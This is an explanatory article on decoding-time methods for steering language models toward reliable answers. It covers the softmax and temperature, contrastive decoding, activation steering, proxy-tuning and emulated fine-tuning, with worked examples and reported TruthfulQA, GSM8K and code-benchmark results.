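# Decoding-time knowledge adaptation and steering of language models toward reliable answers

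## How a model's answer is formed and where it can be changed

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A separate procedure picks one piece, appends it, and runs the model again. A chatbot writes its answers by repeating this loop. Developers usually change what a model writes by training it further, which alters its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine the probabilities. Decoding-time adaptation leaves the weights unchanged and alters either the probabilities just before a piece is picked or the internal quantities from which the model computes them. Researchers have used it to make text less toxic, to imitate a model that took a lot of computation to train while using much less, and to get more reliable factual answers.

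### From scores to a choice of word

The pieces are tokens: words, or parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. At each step the model gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit $z_v$, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into the next-token distribution, a set of positive probabilities that add up to one:

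$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model gives Sydney a logit of 3, Canberra 2 and Melbourne 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5, so the probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a logit equals the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that all tokens share. Sydney is 2.7 times as likely as Canberra because its logit is one unit higher, and $e^1 \approx 2.7$. Raising only Canberra's logit by 1.5 moves Canberra to 61% and Sydney to 37%, which changes the most likely answer from a wrong one to the right one. It is hard to know which logits to raise without knowing the answer in advance. Many methods estimate which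 ones to raise by adding and subtracting the log-probabilities from several predictions.

Decoding turns the model's distributions into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so with the original logits it writes "Sydney" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities and would write "Canberra" in about a quarter of runs. The temperature setting, $T$, divides every logit before the softmax. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of "Sydney" rises to 88% and that of "Canberra" drops to 12%; at $T = 2$, they are 55% and 33%. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and as $T$ grows, the probabilities of all tokens approach equality.

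Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token at each step, which may not produce the most likely sentence, and it tends to fall into repetitive loops. Pure sampling can draw from the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. In an example from Aboulalaâ, the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability, so the chance of drawing at least one of them over 500 tokens is practically 100%. The model then conditions the rest of its answer on that mistake. Practical systems therefore discard the tail before sampling, and several steering methods do the same.

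A likely token can still be false. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to text like its training data, and Aboulalaâ points out that no term in that objective refers to the world. If many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned to predict their text well may rank Sydney first.

### Where the logits come from

Most current language models are transformers, which compute their predictions in a stack of layers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the process in terms of a residual stream. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

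$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{(what layer } l \text{ computes)}$$

Part of each layer's work is attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens. By the last layer, the vector at the final position, $h$, summarises the whole text for the purpose of predicting what follows. Every vocabulary token has a vector of its own, $u_v$, and its logit is the inner product of the two, $z_v = h \cdot u_v$. (Some models add a constant for each token, as in the formula that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives, and most rescale $h$ first.)

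Real models use thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to reproduce the example. Let $h = (2, 1)$, and let the token vectors be $(1, 1)$ for Sydney, $(1, 0)$ for Canberra and $(1, -2)$ for Melbourne. The inner products are 3, 2 and 0, as before. Adding $(0, -2)$ to $h$ to lower Sydney's logit reduces it to 1 and leaves Canberra's at 2, but it also raises Melbourne's to 4, the highest of the three. Changing an activation, meaning any of these internal vectors, can affect every token's logit, not just the one being targeted.

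### What counts as decoding-time adaptation

For a given set of weights and input text, a language model's ordinary computation gives exactly one next-token distribution. Decoding-time adaptation is any method that makes the system generate from a different distribution while the weights and input stay the same. Output steering changes the distribution after the model has computed it. Activation steering changes the activations the model uses to compute it, usually by adding a fixed steering vector.

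Usage in the literature is looser than this. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reserves the word "steering" for changes to activations, but notes that other writers also use it for prompting. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) applies it to logits. *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) groups together all methods that keep the weights frozen, including prompting.

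*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) sorts the main alternatives by what they modify. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Developers use it to turn a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an instruction-tuned model that follows requests. Weight editing changes only selected weights, for instance to replace a single fact. Both methods affect every later prompt until someone restores the old weights, whereas a user can switch steering off between answers.

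The clause about fixed text is needed most to exclude prompting. A different prompt produces different activations and a different distribution, but the rule that leads from text to probabilities stays the same. Retrieval alone is excluded for the same reason, because a search system only finds a document and adds it to the prompt. Retrieval becomes decoding-time adaptation only when the retrieved material changes the distribution by some means other than the prompt. Second-pass self-correction, in which the model criticises its first answer and writes another, is also excluded, because each call can use the model's ordinary distribution. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) classes such procedures as meta-generation, meaning programs that call a model several times as a black box.

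Some borderline methods fit the definition even though they involve training. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes proxy-tuning, in which the experimenter fine-tunes a small model and uses the resulting change in its logits to shift those of a much larger one. Proxy-tuning still counts as decoding-time adaptation because the large model, which produces the answer, keeps its weights. The "no retraining" condition applies only to the model being adapted.

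Temperature also technically meets the definition, since it changes the distribution without changing the weights. Welleck and colleagues put it in the same formal class as methods that combine several models' predictions. Unlike those methods, temperature adds no information about the question. It scales all the gaps between logits by the same factor, so it can never move Canberra above Sydney, and in the example a low temperature makes the wrong answer more frequent. It is best seen as a limiting case of adaptation that changes only the shape of the distribution.

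Adding the same vector at the same layer on every step has exactly the same effect as giving that layer a new constant term, which could be stored with the weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) extends this to weight changes in general through a first-order equivalence that holds for small changes but may fail for large ones. Its trained activation shifts came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while using 0.04% as many trainable parameters. The definition therefore separates methods by where they make the change and how easily it can be removed, not by which behaviours they can produce.

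### Truthful, informative and faithful

A model can draw an answer from two sources. Parametric knowledge is what training stored in the weights, also called the model's memory. Contextual knowledge is the information in the prompt, for example in a retrieved document. A knowledge conflict arises when the two support different answers.

It is hard to tell from a single reply whether a model "knows" something, in the sense that its weights store the answer. Li and colleagues note that users often get a wrong answer in one context and the right one in another, which suggests that the weights stored the answer in both cases. But Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, doubt that anyone could yet decide such cases systematically.

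"Reliable" can mean at least three things: truthful, informative, or faithful to a source document. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a retrieved document wrongly says it is Sydney. The answer "Sydney" is faithful because it agrees with the document, and informative because it answers the question, but it is false. "Canberra" is truthful and informative but unfaithful. "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative, and it neither contradicts the document nor uses it.

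That last reply counts as truthful because Lin and colleagues define a truthful answer as one that avoids asserting anything false. By this definition, a model that said "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. They therefore score informativeness separately, as whether the answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question, and loosely compare truthfulness and informativeness to precision and recall.

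### TruthfulQA

These definitions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that much of the research on truthful decoding relies on. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to provoke "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements that a model produces because people often write them. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

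TruthfulQA selected its first 437 questions adversarially, by trying drafts on GPT-3 and discarding those the model consistently got right. It then added 380 more without testing them. The benchmark measures resistance to popular misconceptions, which is one part of truthfulness. It reveals little about how models handle obscure facts, long texts or specialised fields.

In the main track, generation, the model writes a full answer with greedy decoding, and human judges mark it for truth and informativeness. Because human judging is expensive, Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, GPT-judge, which matched human verdicts on truth 90% to 96% of the time for models left out of its training data. Li and colleagues found that GPT-judge slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness compared with human judges.

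The usual headline figure combines the scores for truth and informativeness in one of two ways. Lin and colleagues count the answers that are both true and informative. A human participant with internet access scored 87% on this count and 94% on truth alone, while the best model of 2021 scored 21% and 58%. Li and colleagues instead describe the combined score as the product of the two rates, which can give a very different result. The best 2021 model gave informative answers 63% of the time (21% true and 42% false), so its product is 58% times 63%, or about 37%, although only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Multiplying the rates assumes that truth and informativeness are independent, but this model was informative more often when its answers were false.

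In the original form of the multiple-choice track, the model writes nothing, and the evaluator computes the probability it assigns to each of several ready-made answers. One version, MC1, checks whether the single correct answer gets the highest probability. This takes little compute and needs no judge, but a steering method can raise the probability of a true reference answer without changing what the model would write. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) reports that model-based judges agree with people more closely than multiple-choice scores do.

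The answer options also contain clues to which answer is true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The benchmark's makers responded with a two-option version in *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. They also found that nearly all models did better with two options than with many, which suggests that models had not been exploiting the extra options much. The new version has 790 pairs, since 27 questions lack a suitable wrong answer, but its options still contain clues. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, fitted a classifier to six surface features such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the project page for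 *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is partly natural in a test about misconceptions, where the right reply is often "No", but it means that a method could gain points merely by making a model more inclined to deny things. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 pairs in which the surface features are almost useless for identifying the true answer.

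### Levels of access

Which methods a person can use depends on how much of the model they can see. Each level below includes the ones above it.

| Access | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Text only | Prompting, retrieval and second drafts |
| Top few log-probabilities | Reweighting the listed tokens, which suits questions with a handful of possible answers |
| All logits | Output steering over the whole vocabulary |
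| Activations | Activation steering, and methods that read predictions from intermediate layers |

A method with access to only a few token probabilities cannot measure or compare the remaining tokens. Proxy-tuning normally needs every logit, but when Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned only the top five log-probabilities at each step. It also started a new reply on every call, so they could not add a token they had chosen and continue from there. They therefore used four-option questions about recent news, which need only a one-letter answer, and raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

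Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that commercial providers were increasingly withholding next-token distributions, for practical and security reasons. Many let users ban tokens or add a fixed bias to chosen logits, but that bias cannot adjust to the text generated so far. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page, parameter support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that a request for the top 20 log-probabilities worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Providers have full access to their own models and can apply any of these methods before the text reaches the user. Outsiders who want logits and activations need a model whose weights they can download, such as the LLaMA models that Li and colleagues used.

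## Adding and subtracting predictions

Most output steering combines three next-token distributions over the same vocabulary. One is the original model's, $p$. Another, $p^+$, comes from a favoured source, whose influence the user wants to increase, and the last, $p^-$, from a disfavoured source. The sources can be other models, or the same model under different conditions. The new log-probability of each token $v$ is

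$$\log p_{\text{new}}(v) = \log p(v) + \lambda\,[\log p^+(v) - \log p^-(v)] - \log Z$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength, and $Z$ is a number, the same for every token, that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Exponentiating both sides gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(v)\left(\frac{p^+(v)}{p^-(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The method multiplies each token's probability by a ratio raised to the power $\lambda$, then rescales. Logits give the same result as log-probabilities because the rescaling cancels the constant by which they differ.

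In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the model gives Sydney 70.5%, Canberra 26% and Melbourne 3.5%. Suppose the favoured source gives these cities 30%, 60% and 10%, and the disfavoured source gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. The ratios of favoured to disfavoured probability are 0.5, 3 and 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$, Canberra rises to 68% and Sydney falls to 31%. At $\lambda = 2$, the ratios are squared and Canberra reaches 93%. Canberra gains on Sydney whenever its ratio is larger than Sydney's, even if the favoured source doesn't rank Canberra first.

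*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) derives such weighted sums from an optimisation problem. For this formula, the new distribution stays close to the original and the favoured source while moving away from the disfavoured one, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off. Distance here means KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The optimisation problem has no term for truth, so any gain in truthfulness has to come from the choice of sources.

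### Multiplying and averaging

The main alternative is to average the probabilities themselves. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes the conventional way to combine language models as taking a weighted average of their next-token distributions and sampling from the result. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) averaged a model's predictions with predictions from similar passages in a text collection, which helped most with rare patterns such as facts.

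Averaging and multiplying differ most on tokens that have a high probability in only one source. Suppose one source gives tokens X, Y and Z probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and another gives them 1%, 19% and 80%. The average is 40.5%, 19% and 40.5%, so about four times in five the system writes a token that had a probability of only 1% in one source. Multiplying the two distributions and rescaling gives Y 69%, because Y is the only token without a very low probability in either source.

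An equal-weight average of two sources keeps at least half of the probability that either one gives a token, so support from one source is enough. In a product, a zero from any source makes the combined probability zero, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Subtraction raises a token when the disfavoured source gives it a very low probability, and the ratio of the favoured source's probability to the disfavoured source's has no upper limit. Subtraction can therefore give a token a higher probability than any source did, which averaging never does.

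The correct operation depends on how the sources relate to each other, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026). Averaging is right when one of several cases applies but we don't know which. Multiplying the odds is right when two calibrated sources have independent evidence and started from the same prior probability. If the sources report 30% and 80% for a yes-or-no question, averaging gives 55%, and multiplying the odds gives 63% if the prior was 50%. Any other prior requires dividing the result by the prior odds once, because both reports already include them. This correction has the same form as the general formula at $\lambda = 1$, with the prior as the disfavoured source. But language models trained on much the same text hardly have independent evidence, so this justification for multiplying the odds rarely applies to them.

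Experiments also leave open whether multiplying predictions works better than averaging them. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) found that products consistently beat token-by-token averaging. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) found that averaging probabilities beat averaging logits, which amounts to raising each distribution to a fractional power and multiplying the results. The paper suggests this is because logits can be poorly calibrated and differ in scale between models.

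### From tone and toxicity to model size

Early methods used opposed predictions to control tone. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a small model on film reviews labelled positive or negative. At each step they ran it twice on the same text, once with each label. They used Bayes' rule to turn the two predictions into the probability that the text would count as positive if a given token came next, then multiplied a larger model's token probabilities by a power of that probability. A word like "cinematic" is likely under both labels, so its effect cancels, and the larger model could write cheerful book chapters without drifting into film reviews. In the simplest case, if $r$ is the ratio $p^+/p^-$ for a token, the probability of the positive class is $r/(1+r)$, which approaches one as $r$ grows.

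In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the ratio from the general formula directly. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then used the difference between their predictions to steer a third. At $\lambda = 2$, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to about 13%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 25 to 32, a moderate loss of fluency. Even about 650 toxic comments were enough to match GeDi. A variant that used the original model in place of the non-toxic one lowered the chance of a toxic continuation to 19%, but perplexity doubled to 52.

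Both methods needed labelled text to train the opposed models. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) instead took two models of different sizes from the same family, such as OPT with 13 billion and with 125 million parameters, and subtracted the small model's log-probabilities from the large one's without further training. Small models become repetitive or incoherent more often than large ones, so the difference should favour whatever the large model does better. Human raters preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the most likely tokens.

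Their version ranks tokens by the ratio alone. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) also includes the large model's own probability in the score. This is the general formula with the large model as both the original and the favoured source, and the ratio-only version is its limit as $\lambda$ grows without bound. Later methods mostly change where the predictions come from. Proxy-tuning contrasts a small model before and after fine-tuning, other methods contrast layers of a single model, and context-aware decoding contrasts a model with and without a supplied text.

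### Why subtraction needs a cutoff

Suppose the right answer is A, and the models give three tokens the following probabilities, with the rest spread over other tokens.

| Token | Large model | Small model | Ratio | Large model × ratio (λ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Junk | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.01 |

Greedy decoding from the large model picks B. Ranking by ratio correctly puts A above B, but it puts the junk token above both, because the large model gives that token almost no probability and the small model gives it a hundred times less. When the score also includes the large model's probability, A ranks first at $\lambda = 1$, and the junk token ranks first only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.6.

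The plausibility cutoff removes the junk token before the comparison. A token stays eligible only if

$$p(v) \ge \tau \max_u p(u)$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the value Li, Holtzman and colleagues used throughout, the threshold is a tenth of 0.45, or 0.045. A and B pass and the junk token fails. In a real example from their paper, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of three in a billion but the highest ratio of any token. When they removed the threshold, MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

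The opposite failure occurs when the right token is obvious. If the large model gives it a probability of 0.99 and the small model 0.98, the ratio is barely above 1. A wrong token with probabilities of 0.005 and 0.0005 has a ratio of 10, so it is chosen instead. This can happen with the second half of "unicorn", because both models are almost certain of it once the first half is there. With the probabilities above, the cutoff is 0.099, which leaves only the right token.

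The cutoff does not help when the large model is moderately sure. Suppose the large model gives the right token a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.10, while the small model gives them 0.55 and 0.01. Both tokens pass the cutoff, and even at $\lambda = 1$ the wrong one wins, by 1.0 to 0.65. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, call this "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models favor that answer, but only the large one gives much weight to "invertebrates", so the vaguer answer wins after subtraction. A higher $\tau$ would remove more of these wrong tokens but make the text less varied.

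One remedy is to subtract less often. In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) subtract only where the model's prediction is unusually uncertain. The prediction they subtract comes from the same model, given a copy of its reasoning in which placeholders replace the tokens it was most confident about. On competition mathematics, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters by roughly 3% to 5%.

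### Does subtraction leave knowledge?

The argument for using subtraction to get more reliable answers assumes that the weak model shares the strong model's errors but lacks its knowledge. Subtracting the weak model's predictions should therefore cancel the errors and leave the knowledge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to removing background noise from a recording.

For a right token and a wrong one, the argument comes down to a single inequality. Let $o_s$ be the strong model's odds of the right token over the wrong one, and $o_w$ the weak model's. If the strong model is both the original and the favoured source, the new odds are

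$$o_{\text{new}} = o_s\left(\frac{o_s}{o_w}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The odds improve exactly when $o_s > o_w$. In the worked example, the strong model's odds of A over B are 0.89 and the weak model's are 0.22, so at $\lambda = 1$ the odds rise to 3.6. The weak model must give the wrong answer higher odds than the strong model does; it isn't enough for both to make the same mistake.

The premise that small and large models share errors holds well for repetition. Li, Holtzman and colleagues report that, with greedy decoding, the rate of repeated four-word sequences was 71% for GPT-2 XL and still 40% for the much larger GPT-3 Davinci. The premise fails where the weak model's most likely output is already good. In summarisation, subtracting a small model's predictions made the results worse.

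Wrong answers are harder to remove by subtraction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often agree, especially when both models are accurate overall. A weaker source therefore tends to share fewer of the strong model's errors, while a stronger source has more of the knowledge that subtraction is supposed to preserve. O'Brien and Lewis saw the second problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where subtracting a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a 65-billion-parameter one helped, but subtracting a 7-billion-parameter model did harm. The kind of error also matters. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in models that answer questions about sound recordings, subtraction reliably corrected uncertain guesses but was relatively poor at correcting confident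 false statements and flawed reasoning.

**Missing knowledge.** In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this premise directly in models that take images as well as text. Their weak source was the same model with a noisy image, a misleading instruction or most of the useful image information removed. A simple classifier could still detect from the weak source's activations whether an object was in the picture. Because both sides of the subtraction contained that information, it largely cancelled out.

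They also traced the apparent gains in image captions to the cutoff, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. One model named an absent object in 57.4% of captions with plain sampling, 57.2% with both the cutoff and subtraction of the noisy-image prediction, 53.4% with the cutoff alone, and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Replacing the subtracted difference with random noise gave 51.4%.

That explanation can't account for all the results for text. The most likely token always passes the cutoff, so the cutoff alone never changes greedy decoding. Yet O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding both with and without the subtraction, and the 65-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at $\lambda = 0.25$. The subtraction must have caused that gain. But at $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy fell by about two points on each of two tests of factual recall.

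Subtraction keeps whatever differs between the sources, and knowledge is only one such difference. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) subtracts a base model from its further-trained version to separate instruction-following from stored knowledge. Chang and colleagues warn that subtraction can reverse the weak model's bias if the two models learned from different text. For example, if the weak model mentions Biden more often than the strong one does, subtraction could push the output towards naming Trump as president in the wrong years.

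Chang and colleagues offer another reading of why subtraction works at all: it extrapolates. Suppose a token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows. Then adding $\lambda$ times the difference between the large and small models gives the logit of a hypothetical model of size

$$n_{\text{large}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{large}}}{n_{\text{small}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

For models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters and $\lambda = 1$, the extrapolation corresponds to a model with about 680 billion parameters. This explains why a large size gap helps. The risk is that the trend may not continue or may not lead towards the truth.

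That condition fails when only the large model makes an error. Suppose the numbers in the worked example stay the same, but B is the right answer and A is a misconception that only the large model has learned. The large model alone would answer B, but subtraction multiplies A's score by 4 and leaves B's unchanged, so the combined system answers A. The cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the large model gives A a high enough probability to pass it.

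Results on TruthfulQA are consistent with this danger, although they don't isolate such errors. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) subtracted the predictions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from those of the 65-billion-parameter one. The share of truthful written answers rose from 50.2% to 75.0%, but refusals, which count as truthful, rose from 19.1% to 44.6%. The multiple-choice score MC1 fell from 30.8% to 29.3%. In *DHI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that MC1 fell from 37.7% to 33.7% with Llama 2 chat models of 70 and 7 billion parameters, while two other multiple-choice scores rose slightly.

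Guo and colleagues respond by deliberately training a weak model to make factual errors and subtracting its predictions. They fine-tune it to avoid the correct words where an answer states a fact, while keeping the rest of the sentence fluent. Their method averaged 53.2 over the three multiple-choice scores, while the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2 with or without the smaller chat model subtracted. However, the training cannot ensure that the weak model's errors are the ones the strong model would make. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) therefore combines several weak models, on the grounds that any single one covers only some kinds of failure.

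## Bringing in knowledge from another model or a data store

In proxy-tuning, the original in the general formula is a large model without fine-tuning. The favoured source is a small fine-tuned model, and the disfavoured source is the same small model before fine-tuning.

### Deriving proxy-tuning

The derivation starts from an identity that Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, state for the logits of any fine-tuned model:

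$$z_{\text{tuned}} = z_{\text{base}} + (z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

For a large model, the term in brackets is unknown until someone pays for the fine-tuning. Proxy-tuning substitutes the same term from a small model:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{large base}} + \lambda\,(z_{\text{small tuned}} - z_{\text{small base}})$$

Liu and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments. At this value, the result is exact if fine-tuning shifts each token's logit by the same amount in both models, up to a constant shared by all tokens. The mathematics does not guarantee that this condition holds.

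Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A large base model stores the right facts but may reply with a year. A small tuned model replies with a place, but often the wrong one. With invented probabilities for three tokens, the calculation looks like this:

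| Token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio (tuned to base) | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1955 | 50% | 50% | 2% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Paris | 40% | 20% | 38% | 1.9 | 78% |
| Boston | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2 | 20% |

The large model alone would answer "1955" and the small tuned model "Boston", but combining them gives the right answer, Paris. Fine-tuning the small model made the year much less likely and hardly changed the odds between the two cities, so the combination ranks Paris above Boston, as the large model does.

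The method fails if fine-tuning also raises the small model's probability for its wrong answer. Suppose fine-tuning had moved Boston to 90% and Paris to 8%. The ratios would then be 3 and 0.4, and the combined system would answer "Boston".

### Fine-tuning as a reward

Mitchell and colleagues reached the same formula independently, under the name emulated fine-tuning. They treat fine-tuning as a search for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The solution is

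$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $y$ is a whole answer, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\,[\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y)] + \text{constant}$$

Every fine-tuned model therefore has an implied reward, even if its developers never used an explicit one. Emulated fine-tuning takes this reward from a small pair of models and applies it to a large base model. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes proxy-tuning as almost the same approach. Here, doubling the strength $\lambda$ has the same effect as halving the penalty $\beta$.

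The formula applies to whole answers, and practical systems only approximate it by rescaling the probabilities at every token. Any two models define some reward, so the algebra can't show that a reward taken from a small model suits a large one.

Mitchell and colleagues tested this with three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon) and 512 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. Adding the small models' difference to a large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. Adding the large models' difference to a small base model mostly improved how helpful the answers seemed. This fits the view that a model gets most of its facts from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that fine-tuning mainly changes how it uses them. The measurements are rough, though. In a separate check, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed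 only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. When Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

### Results with Llama 2

Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. For general instruction-following, the small tuned model was the chat version of Llama 2. For code it was CodeLlama-Python, and for trivia and one of the mathematics tests they fine-tuned a small model on the task's training questions. The table gives the scores, in per cent, for the largest model.

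| Test | 70B base | 7B tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA, answers judged true | 60.0 | not given | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| School mathematics, chat tuning | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| School mathematics, task tuning | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
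| TriviaQA, task tuning | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| CodexEval (writing Python functions) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned one across five tests of the chat-tuned version, including tests of open-ended instructions and toxic text. It closed only about half of the gap on school mathematics, but the proxy-tuned model outperformed the directly tuned one on TruthfulQA's written answers.

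Code was the weakest case. The proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model barely beat the 7-billion-parameter code model on CodexEval and did worse than it on DS-1000, so the large model added little or nothing. Rearranging the formula helps to explain this:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{small tuned}} + (z_{\text{large base}} - z_{\text{small base}})$$

Read this way, proxy-tuning gives a small specialist the benefit of larger general pretraining. Liu and colleagues suggest that this benefit is of little use to a model already specialised in code. Alternatively, a large model may learn far more from the same code training than a small one does, which would make the difference between the tuned and untuned small models too poor a substitute for tuning the large model directly.

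Proxy-tuning can make a large model use a format it would otherwise almost never produce. The training answers for school mathematics put the final number after four hash signs, and more than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' answers used this format.

### Preserved knowledge or changed style

Liu and colleagues suggest that proxy-tuning may preserve a large model's knowledge better than direct tuning does, because changing the weights can overwrite knowledge stored in them. Their main evidence is that 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were judged true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. Refusals don't explain the difference, since the two models gave informative answers at similar rates (92.8% for proxy-tuning and 93.8% for direct tuning), and the proxy-tuned model also gave more answers that were both true and informative.

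The other results give the claim little support. On multiple-choice questions with up to four options, the directly tuned model was nine points ahead. On TriviaQA, which tests recall more directly, the two were level at 70 billion parameters, but direct tuning led by 59.5% to 55.9% at 13 billion. Direct tuning also did better on factual accuracy in Mitchell and colleagues' results, where emulation recovered only part of its gain.

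Token-level analysis suggests where the gain on written answers came from. Liu and colleagues identified the tokens whose probability rose most when they proxy-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA. These tokens typically appeared in phrases like "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Such wording helps on a test of popular misconceptions, even if the model recalls no additional facts. In mathematics answers, the chosen token's probability rose by an average of 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that proxy-tuning contributes more to reasoning steps than to factual statements. But a base model may already be fairly sure of the result once the left side is written, which leaves less room for the result's probability to rise.

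Small changes to factual tokens are consistent with the large model's knowledge being mostly preserved, but they do not show that direct tuning destroys that knowledge. The TriviaQA scores suggest that direct tuning does not have to.

A difference in prompting also partly explains the 32-point gain over the base model. The chat models received a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question, that told them not to share false information. The base model had no such prompt when it answered alone. Liu and colleagues found that the prompt dramatically improved the chat models' performance, and the proxy-tuned system benefited from it through the small chat model.

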